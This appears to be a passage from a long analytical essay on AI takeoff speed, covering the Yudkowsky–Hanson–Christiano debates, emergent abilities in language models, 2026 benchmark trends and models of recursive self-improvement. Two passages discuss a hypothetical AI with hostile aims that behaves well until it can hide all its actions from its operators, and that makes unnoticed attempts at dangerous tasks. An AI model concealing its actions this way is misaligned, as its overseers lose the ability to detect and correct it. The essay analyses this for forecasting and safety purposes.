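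Another commenter argued that evolution improves brains by small steps, each useful on its own, so the human algorithm can't be all-or-nothing. Byrnes replied that a half-built version may well be useful to an animal while doing nothing that language models can't already do, so observers would not be impressed until the work was nearly finished. Someone else compared the situation to copying a steam engine part by part. Inventors developed the engine through cruder versions that worked, but the copy may not run until the last part is in place.

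Byrnes has shown how a long stretch of unimpressive progress could precede an abrupt change. But his estimate that the remaining work would take 0 to 30 person-years rests mostly on the core being simple, and a simple core doesn't by itself make that work short. His comparison of language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo also fits his argument poorly, because those programs were already good players. By that analogy, language models would take over much human work before the new method surpassed them, and AI would already have changed the world by then.

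### When machines overtake people

Even a smooth rise in intelligence could have abrupt consequences if it crossed a threshold. Going from slightly less capable than a person to slightly more capable might cross one, because people occupy an unusual position in the world.

AI Impacts answers that people differ widely in skill, so "a person" is not a single level, and a machine may surpass an accountant at some tasks years before others. Developers needed many years to bring chess and Go programs from amateur to champion level. But a single training run can cover that distance much faster. The critic of *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* cited a version of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Between hours 15 and 40 of its training, it went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to above the best. He warned that progress within one run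 can look misleadingly quick. AI Impacts would reconsider if evidence showed that people differ very little in some ability that matters nearly everywhere.

Competition should also soften the effect of thresholds. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times as useful once their bullets exceed 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might jump, but value for money would not, because the much better gun would also have a much higher price. AI Impacts presents this as theory and cites nuclear weapons as partial support.

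The reply works for abilities that customers want, but Yudkowsky's example in the 2021 exchange is an ability nobody would pay for: an AI's ability to hide its actions from its operators. Suppose an AI has aims its operators would reject and can hide 95 percent of what it does. It has good reason to behave well, since they would catch it if it didn't. That reason disappears once the AI is certain it can hide everything. A small gain in skill could therefore cause a large change in behavior, with no market demand to make the change gradual. The example assumes bad aims, so it cannot show that the danger exists, but it does show why years of good behavior might be poor evidence that a system is safe.

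AI Impacts thinks it is a mistake to expect a jump just because a developer who has trained one human-level system can soon run a huge number of them. All software is easy to copy, and a new audio player causes no upheaval because every computer already has one that is slightly worse. Copying can amplify a jump with another cause, but it is hard to see how it could start one.

The last of these arguments is about uneven skills. To replace a person in a job, a machine must be good enough at every part of it, and by the time it is good enough at its weakest skill, it will probably be far better than people at others. By the time self-driving cars are safe enough for general use, they may be superhuman at noticing cyclists, so cyclists' safety might jump when the cars become common. Likewise, the first AI able to replace people in general would be far above human level in many ways.

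AI Impacts replies that this should happen whenever one kind of process replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also use a machine's strengths before it is ready to replace them. Drivers already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars will bring no leap in navigation. AI Impacts admits that some strengths can't be used this way. For example, a human driver can't benefit from the speed of a computer that thinks quickly but can't steer safely. The argument for a jump would be stronger if historians had missed a pattern of such jumps, or if there were a reason people could not use AI's separate skills along the way.

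People now use AI for the tasks it does well, such as programming and translation, and do the rest themselves. Many of its strengths have therefore arrived piecemeal, which counts against an abrupt jump. But this pattern also means that an AI able to do everything a person can do would probably out-reason people by a wide margin from the start, which is premise 2 of the argument.

### Hanson, Christiano and the meaning of "slow"

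These arguments developed largely through two disputes that Yudkowsky had with people who expected gradual change. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts. They later collected the posts in a book, along with a transcript of their 2011 live debate. Hanson expected AI to transform the world as agriculture and industry had, through many inventions spread over decades or centuries, with no single decisive moment. He thought the first human-like AIs would be uploaded human brains. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers built human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would make it superintelligent in between a few hours and a few years.

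Garfinkel distinguished between sudden emergence and an explosive aftermath. The chimpanzee and missing-algorithm arguments support sudden emergence, while the self-improvement argument mainly supports an explosive aftermath. Garfinkel was not persuaded that the classic arguments made a discontinuity likely.

In a 2018 essay, Christiano accepted that growth would become explosive once AI was advanced enough, but disputed what would happen before then. He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. The same order would hold at other scales, with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

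"Slow" is misleading here. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows about 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be faster than any economic change in recorded history. He also described it as AI changing the world sooner, because weaker AI has large effects earlier in his scenario. Yudkowsky called that disingenuous, since people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that readers will take the word to mean that AI is far off, and prefers "smooth" and "sharp". *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a takeoff to the slopes of Mount Everest, which are continuous but dangerously steep. The essay summarizes Tom Davidson's model,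 in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

A simplified model in a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, evidently by Christiano, shows where he draws the line between slow and fast takeoff. People produce one unit of output a year, and AI adds an amount that triples annually. Total output first doubles within a year when AI's output goes from one unit to three, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced only 1/81 of a unit, so the total was about 1.01. Over those four years the total rose to 2, which is almost a doubling. Ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference, so the takeoff counts as slow.

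If AI's output quadruples each year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.5 to 3. In the four years before that, the total rises only from about 1.0 to 1.5, and ordinary growth doesn't add enough to complete a doubling. The takeoff counts as fast, although nothing in the model jumps. The test therefore measures how steep growth is and can't detect a break in trend. According to the comment, people and AI are also worth more together than separately, which would raise output earlier and make a slow takeoff more likely.

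AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same test to estimates of world output since prehistoric times, asking whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found two apparent cases. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled within four thousand years. An earlier doubling, between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably also came without a slower one before it. Estimates for such early periods are sparse, but the earlier case seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, one of the gradualists' favorite comparisons. In the case of the Industrial Revolution, a slower doubling did come first.

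Yudkowsky rejected world economic output as a measure of the danger. He expects growth to follow its usual trend until an AI kills everyone, because regulations and institutions delay the economic effects of weaker systems. A vaccine that AI designs in an hour instead of a day still has to wait for approval, but a hostile superintelligence would act without approval.

### The predictions in 2026

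Hanson's route through uploaded brains looks unlikely, since machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading. But AI has so far spread through many products and companies, as he expected of a gradual revolution, and no single project has gone from obscurity to dominance. That fits the first part of his forecast better than it fits Yudkowsky's 2008 prediction, although Yudkowsky expected the leap to begin only after human-like AI existed.

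World output is still growing at roughly its usual rate in 2026, with no sign yet of either the four-year doubling or the one-year doubling. Yudkowsky predicted this for the period before a catastrophe, and Christiano would also expect it if transformative AI were still some way off, so their forecasts look alike until very late.

The calm makes a slow takeoff harder if powerful AI comes soon. Suppose world output has grown by 3 percent a year since October 2024. To complete a four-year doubling by October 2028, it would need to grow by about 37 percent in each of the next two years. In the comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, the writer had already raised the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 percent to between 40 and 50. Almost all of that probability was for outcomes close to the boundary between slow and fast, and the chance of the kind of leap that Yudkowsky's allies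 describe had fallen below 10 percent. The writer thought the biggest question was how much revenue general AI would earn before it transformed the economy, and that a slow takeoff would be very likely if it earned tens of trillions of dollars a year. AI companies' revenue has since grown far beyond the few billion dollars estimated in the comment, but it is still far below tens of trillions.

In his 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano also expected AI to attract hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in investment. He expected abrupt advances like AlphaGo to become rarer as a result, because he thought they happened in fields where few people were trying. Yudkowsky was mildly skeptical that the money would come. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure, so Christiano was right about the investment. Whether it has made progress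 smoother depends on how the abilities of language models have developed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one thing to bet on, which was whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, before 2025. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano*, Yudkowsky thought a win, under a specific definition, was somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, months after the deadline but much earlier than most people had expected. The result slightly favors Yudkowsky because it suggests that AI could improve faster than Christiano thought. It is almost no evidence about whether AI capability jumps, because a steep but steady trend could also have produced it.

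Byrnes's forecast is still untested. He expects another approach to overtake language models, and the leading systems of 2026 were developed from those models. Their progress doesn't refute him, since he predicts a short path only after the other approach begins to do things they can't. But as they improve, a new approach must do more before anyone notices it. If he is right that little work would then remain, there would be even less warning.

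## Whether language models gain abilities suddenly

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its training loss measures how badly it predicts. Loss falls so smoothly and regularly as developers add computing power, parameters and data that they can forecast it before training a model. But people care less about loss than about whether a model can add numbers, write a working program or break into a computer. In the early 2020s, some of these abilities seemed to appear suddenly.

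### Emergent abilities and how to score them

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper plots published test scores against the amount of computation used to train each model. In eight plots, covering five families of models, scores stay near the level of random guessing and then rise well above it. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters, when the score rose sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but models with 70 billion to 280 billion did much better.

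These results were hard to forecast. Even the largest GPT-3 model failed to beat chance on a test called Word in Context, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which was about three times as large, later beat chance without a significant change in architecture.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jump often lies in the scoring. Suppose that a task has *L* steps and a model gets each step right with probability *p*. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets every step right is *p* to the power *L*. For a task of ten steps:

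| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

The model improves steadily in the middle column, but in the last column it seems useless at first and then improves quickly. A small test exaggerates the effect, because a model with a 0.6 percent success rate will more often than not score zero on a test of 100 questions. The simple formula used here assumes that errors are independent, which they aren't, but its curves look much like the published ones.

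Schaeffer and his coauthors then rescored GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of giving credit only for a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict score but added many more questions, even the smallest model beat chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, they found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centered AI that bigger models perform better, but that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts.

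Wei and colleagues had already conceded that strict scoring could disguise gradual gains. They thought this explanation was incomplete because some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens exactly right. But multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a model whose hidden score rises with the logarithm of its size, and a test that records only whether that score exceeds a cutoff. The recorded result goes from 0 to 1 at the cutoff, even though the hidden score rises gradually.

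The critique is right about many of the published plots, but all-or-nothing success is often what matters in practice. A bank transfer with nine of ten digits right goes to the wrong account, and a program with one fatal bug may not run at all. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, leaves open whether an ability is still emergent if it looks abrupt under a pass-or-fail score and smooth under a finer one. In such a case, the model's accuracy per step rises smoothly past a threshold, and people who watched only the final result would be surprised. The critique gives them a way to avoid the surprise if they know which steps to measure.

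### Whether training loss predicts abilities

Some abilities seem to have a threshold even with better scoring methods. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares more than 30 models of different sizes, all trained on the same mixture of text. Models with the same training loss got about the same scores on twelve tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exams and math word problems, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives the correct next tokens is e^−2.2, or about 11 percent.

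Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with a continuous measure, the probability that the models assigned to the right answer, and the threshold remained. The abilities began abruptly at the threshold, but scores then climbed gradually. Developers can forecast when a model will reach a given loss, but they can't use this to forecast a new ability unless they already know its threshold.

Later results seem to conflict, but they show that an ability can be unpredictable without being sudden. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39 percent). The other 28 did not all show jumps. On some, better models did worse, and on others the results were noisy, went up and down, or had no trend. The pattern could also change with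 details of the setup, such as the number of answer choices.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. The team, at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and found that one formula fitted the results on twelve popular benchmarks:

−log *Q* = *A* / *C*^α

Here *Q* is accuracy (adjusted so that guessing counts as zero), *C* is the amount of training computation, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. If a certain increase in computation halves the right-hand side, each such increase replaces accuracy with its square root, so a model that starts at 1 percent goes to 10, 32, 56 and then 75 percent. Schaeffer's argument predicts the same shape if loss per step follows a power law. With constants fitted on smaller models, the formula predicted the accuracy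 of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation to within about two percentage points on average.

But Krajewski's team left out of the fit any model that scored less than five points above chance, because those results were too noisy. The formula therefore predicts how an ability will grow once it has appeared, but is much weaker evidence about when a new ability will appear. The team also trained its models consistently, which probably explains some of the difference from the 39 percent. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small models can reveal about large ones, better scoring reduces irregular results but doesn't eliminate them, and loss corresponds closely to ability as long as the training data stays the same. Companies change their data and methods between generations of models, so that relationship is of limited help in forecasting their next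 system.

### Luck in training

Most plots of emergent abilities show one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They repeated the training with hundreds of random seeds, which set each model's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models split into one cluster that failed and another that mostly succeeded. The share that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

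A developer who trains one model at each size could therefore see a jump simply because the smaller model was unlucky and the larger one lucky. The two clusters remained when the team used a continuous score, so the jump was not an artifact of the scoring method. Models did need a minimum size to succeed, but it was well below the size at which most of them succeeded.

The team found the same pattern in a real language model. They took the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reset its last layer with 80 different seeds and trained each copy further on a mix of news and exam questions. Some copies scored near zero on MMLU, while others scored 25 percent or more. Guessing would score 25 percent, so much of the gap came from learning to answer in the right format rather than from knowing more.

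Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside the network for the cause of sudden gains in ability. They used Pythia, a family of open models with public snapshots saved during training, and studied ten training runs with different random seeds at each of five model sizes. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All models with 160 million or 410 million parameters did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. In the run the researchers plotted, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive snapshots.

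The leap coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens to draw on. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later snapshot into the earlier one, the earlier model could do most of what the later one could. The rest of the network was already in place. These are tiny models doing simple tasks, but the result shows that an ability can depend on one last component. Byrnes's argument about a half-built brain-like AI also requires this to be possible.

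### Transitions inside networks

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* reports that Lu and colleagues attributed supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, linguistic knowledge and in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in a prompt, such as a few worked examples, to do better on what comes next. If they are right, jumps on many separate tests may share a source. However, in-context learning can itself arrive abruptly.

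In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied 34 models during training. An induction head is an attention head that looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever came after it. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a story, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". In every model with more than one layer, these heads formed in a narrow window, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models' benefit from earlier text more than doubled, then stayed roughly constant.

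In small models, the researchers showed that the heads caused in-context learning. Disabling the heads greatly reduced it, and altering the architecture so that even a one-layer model could form such heads made it appear there too. In large models they had only a correlation, sometimes based on 15 snapshots. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, later found that in a simplified setting the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the text's length, so the timing of an abrupt change can be predictable.

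In a large model, this transition comes 1 or 2 percent of the way through training, long before anyone uses the model. It is evidence that training can produce abrupt qualitative changes, but it doesn't cause a sudden jump in ability from one released model to the next.

Grokking is a different kind of transition, in which a network memorizes its training examples first and learns the general rule much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network trained on half of the division problems in arithmetic modulo 97 (arithmetic that wraps around at 97, as a clock does at 12) and tested on the other half. The network answered the training problems almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of solving the test problems until about 100,000 steps, and needed nearly a million to master them. The improvement took most of the run, and looks sudden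 mainly on a graph with a logarithmic time axis.

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows how such a network learns to add. The network turns each number into a rotation around a circle and combines the rotations. This mechanism grew gradually while the test score was still poor, and the network later removed what it had memorized. Measuring the mechanism would have shown progress during the plateau. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier snapshots, so they need to know what the network will learn before they can track its progress.

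Recent studies have looked for grokking in more realistic training. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) tests for a similar delay in how small language models learn grammar. The largest such study, *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (Li, Fan and Zhou, 2025), examined ten snapshots of a 7-billion-parameter model. Groups of training examples went through the transition at different times, and harder material took longer, so there was no single moment when the model began to generalize to everything. If frontier models learn the same way, many small transitions at different times could add up to smooth progress overall.

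### Three measures of the same progress

Tests of leading models in 2026 show how much the impression of a jump depends on the measure. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules players must work out for themselves, and people can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) reported that the best AI score at the test's release was 0.5 percent. The foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's model scored about 30 percent in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent in September with the same standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026).

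The benchmark was new in March, so this rise, though it looks very abrupt, had no earlier trend to break. Test designers also tend to choose problems that people can solve and current models can't, so scores on a new benchmark often start near zero and rise steeply. The scores rose faster after July than before it in percentage points, but not in odds (0.5 percent is 1 to 199), which rose about 85-fold from March to July and about fourfold from July to September. Three scores from two companies aren't enough to establish a trend on either scale. Scores also depend on the harness. On the day that Astra scored 62.7 percent, it scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

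The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated), Epoch AI estimated that the best score had grown about 90 percent faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its September 2026 data show growth of about 14 points a year since September 2024. The index has thus risen fairly steadily since the earlier acceleration, and the months in which ARC-AGI-3 scores soared don't stand out. If the faster pace has lasted since April 2024, the index has gradually moved about two years ahead of its old trend (0.9 × 2.4 years). AI Impacts counts progress as even a moderate jump only if a single advance puts it ten years ahead of trend.

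METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, two Anthropic models released in 2025. It estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) put the doubling time at 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure, which requires 80 percent success.

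This growth is also fast and fairly regular. A model's horizon can grow very quickly while its accuracy per step barely seems to change. By the formula for multi-step tasks, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps in a row, and one that gets 99.9 percent right has the same chance of completing about 690.

A leap in time horizons might not show up in METR's measurements. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached "at least 16 hours". If the next model could do work that takes a person sixteen months, it would get the same label. METR's results are therefore good evidence that progress was steady up to early 2026, but very weak evidence about what has happened since.

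Horizons also grow so fast that even a drastic leap would equal only a short period of normal progress. If horizons double every four months, a model that went overnight from 16-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks would be only about 13 months ahead of trend.

Averaging explains most of the difference between the index and the single test. If a hundred abilities each appeared overnight, at times spread evenly over ten years, an index that counted them would rise steadily by ten a year. So the Epoch index is good evidence against a sudden leap in general capability, which the strongest form of premise 1 requires. But it can't rule out a leap in one ability, which may be enough to do harm.

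### What to measure for a dangerous ability

For a dangerous ability, the result that matters is success at the whole task in realistic conditions. An intruder who completes only nine of the ten steps of a break-in does not get in. But the overall success rate can look reassuringly close to zero while accuracy per step improves, as in the ten-step table.

The success rate at which a model becomes dangerous depends on the consequences of failure. If a model succeeds 0.6 percent of the time and can make 100 independent attempts that nobody notices, it has about a 45 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The danger then begins at a success rate that a small test would probably record as zero. If one failure would expose the attempt, as with Yudkowsky's example of an AI that hides its actions from its operators, an AI would need to be far more reliable for an attempt to be worthwhile. The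 danger could then appear late and abruptly.

Evaluators therefore also need a measure that changes before a model can complete the whole task. They can score each step separately, though a model that can do every step in isolation might still fail at a real task. They can also train the model further on the task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that such training makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. By varying the amount of training data, they could estimate when later models would show the ability without the extra training. They tested the method on four standard benchmarks where larger models had already shown the jump.

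Signs inside the network might also give warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, reports predicting when abilities would appear in individual training runs of small models. One test was designed to mislead a simple internal sign, using models that could never gain the ability. That sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a combination of signs gave no false alarms. The paper is a preprint by one researcher, and Howe notes that the snapshots available from public models can't be used to test forecasts for individual runs.

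All three methods require evaluators to choose an ability in advance, because they can't divide a task into steps, train a model on it or look for its precursors if nobody has thought of it.

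## Self-improving AI as a source of a jump

The history of technology may be a poor guide to AI once AI does the inventing, because no ship, bomb or plane could design its own successor. Good's 1965 argument depends on this difference. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow.

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises imply that the machine could build a better one, but not how much better or how soon. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that scores 10 points higher on some test, the successor adds 5 points, the next one 2.5, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) similarly objects to Good that even full automation of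 AI research need not cause an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or if one part of the process holds up the rest.

### How the loop works

The loop starts when AI does some of the work of AI research, which includes having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff worked like those of any other technology company until 2023, writing code and documents on laptops. They then began to copy short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 they used agents that could write and edit whole files.

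The research often improves AI by making it more efficient, so developers need less computing power to reach the same level of ability. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match the loss of the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means it halved about every nine months.

Better AI then does more research, both because each copy may be more capable and because companies can run more copies. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, a company can run twice as many copies on the same chips, whereas human researchers take decades to grow up and train. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarizes a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark and others. The group includes senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. They point out that only thousands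 of people now work on the most advanced AI, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions more.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip design, or helps produce more chips. The software loop could probably run fastest because it doesn't require building a factory between rounds, and most of the dispute is about that loop.

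Observers disagree about whether Good's loop has begun. According to *When AI Builds AI*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some people see today's AI-assisted research as the loop's early stage. Others think it is more like the switch from paper to spreadsheets, which made people faster but didn't start a self-reinforcing process.

### Bostrom's ratio

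In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to gain one more unit of intelligence. For example, if researchers supply 100 units of effort a month and recalcitrance is 50, the system gains 2 units of intelligence a month.

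Once a system helps to design its successors, optimization power, the effort put into improving the system, increases with its intelligence. If recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it) stays the same and all the effort comes from the system, intelligence grows exponentially, so each doubling takes equally long. Growth is faster if, as Bostrom assumed, recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence. Suppose outside researchers alone could double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system initially contributes as much as they do. Under Bostrom's assumption, its intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite after 18.

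The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the evidence for falling recalcitrance. Bostrom inferred it partly from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and assumed that the effort behind such progress had been roughly constant. But research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and companies sustained the doublings only by spending far more on research. Recalcitrance was therefore rising, and a more realistic model should let improvements become harder to find.

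### A growth model

Let *S* be the level of AI software and *L* the amount of AI labor that goes into research. Suppose that

growth rate of *S* = *c* × *L*^*a* × *S*^(−*b*)

where the growth rate is a percentage per year and *c* is a constant. The exponent *a* measures how much extra labor speeds up research, and *b* measures how quickly research gets harder as the software improves. If *b* is 1, software that is twice as good takes twice as much effective effort to improve by the next 1 percent.

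If AI does all the research and its labor grows in proportion to *S*, the growth rate becomes

*c* × *S*^(*a* − *b*)

When *a* is greater than *b*, the growth rate rises as the software improves. When *b* is greater than *a*, the growth rate falls, even though AI does all the work. Each doubling of *S* takes 2^(*b* − *a*) times as long as the one before.

If *b* = 1 and *a* = 1.2, each doubling takes 87 percent as long as the last, and all the doublings together take 1 / (1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 times as long as the first. If *a* is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 23 percent longer than the last. An *a* above 1 would be odd for a human team, whose members often duplicate each other's work, but here *a* must also account for any rise in the quality of each AI copy.

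The table gives the total time for different improvements, as a multiple of the time taken by the first doubling.

| Improvement in software | *a* = 1.2 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 3.9 | 5 | 7.9 |
| About 1,000-fold | 5.8 | 10 | 30 |
| About 1,000,000-fold | 7.2 | 20 | 273 |

The calendar time depends just as much on how long the first doubling takes. If it takes nine months, roughly the recent pace, the accelerating case would end in a little under six years. If a huge AI workforce cut the first doubling to one month, that would fall to about eight months.

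The model predicts infinitely good software, so it must break down before that point. Thorstad mentions a famous population model from 1960 that fitted the rapid growth of the time and implied an infinite world population by 2026, but growth slowed. AI software must also run into limits, since every task takes some minimum amount of computation and every training run takes time. As these limits get closer, *b* will rise or *a* will fall. The model also assumes full automation. If people still have to approve each experiment, useful labor can't keep growing in proportion to *S*.

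The number of doublings before growth reaches its limits is therefore what matters in practice. Ten would be enough for a thousandfold improvement, and a short burst could be very dangerous even if growth then stopped.

### Estimates of the returns

Cunningham and colleagues give a more general version of the condition *a* > *b*. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1 percent. Better algorithms change how hard the next discovery is, and they also make AI more capable, which helps it do research. The strength of this second effect is the elasticity of capability with respect to algorithms multiplied by the elasticity of research progress with respect to capability. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects add up to more than 1. In the simple model, the first effect is 1 − *b* and the second is *a*, so the condition reduces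 to *a* > *b*.

Cunningham and colleagues report that studies of past software progress, including work by researchers at Epoch AI and Forethought, have found that the first path isn't strong enough alone. The outcome then depends on how much AI adds.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if hardware stopped improving on the day AI could fully automate AI research. In a companion paper from 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the ratio of *a* to *b* at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes both the accelerating and the slowing cases in the table, and the central estimate is only just above the line between them. They gave about a 60 percent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about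 a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated similar returns in 2024 from the history of several kinds of software. Their estimate was somewhat below the dividing line for the chess program Stockfish and above it for computer vision, both with wide uncertainty. These estimates are hard to improve much with historical data because companies rarely publish how much research effort went into an improvement, and because effort and computing power grew together, which makes it difficult to tell which caused the progress.

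### Whether computing power would run short

Researchers need chips as well as ideas. If the number of AI researchers rose from thousands to millions while the number of chips stayed the same, they would have to share the experiments that the chips could run. Adding more researchers might then help very little. In the model, *a* would fall toward zero as labor grew.

A jump from self-improving AI depends on whether research labor can substitute for computing power. Better researchers may choose their experiments more carefully, run them at a smaller scale, or notice sooner that one has failed. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this substitution using a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In one specification, labor and computing power were substitutes. In another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models, they were complements,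 so a shortage of chips would severely limit self-improvement. The second specification assumes that useful experiments must keep pace with the size of the largest models, and the data couldn't show whether that is true.

Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If twice as many experiments fit on the same chips each time software efficiency doubles, the compute bottleneck eases as AI improves itself. But past algorithmic progress came while developers were using more and more chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that it may have depended on that growth, and that limits on electric power and capital could slow the supply of chips.

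A bottleneck might also slow the loop without stopping it. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, AI progress might speed up only fiftyfold because they would still have to wait for experiments. Even a tenth of that speedup would fit five years of progress into one.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then become several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person, as the hypothesis he disputes requires. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Even if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years.

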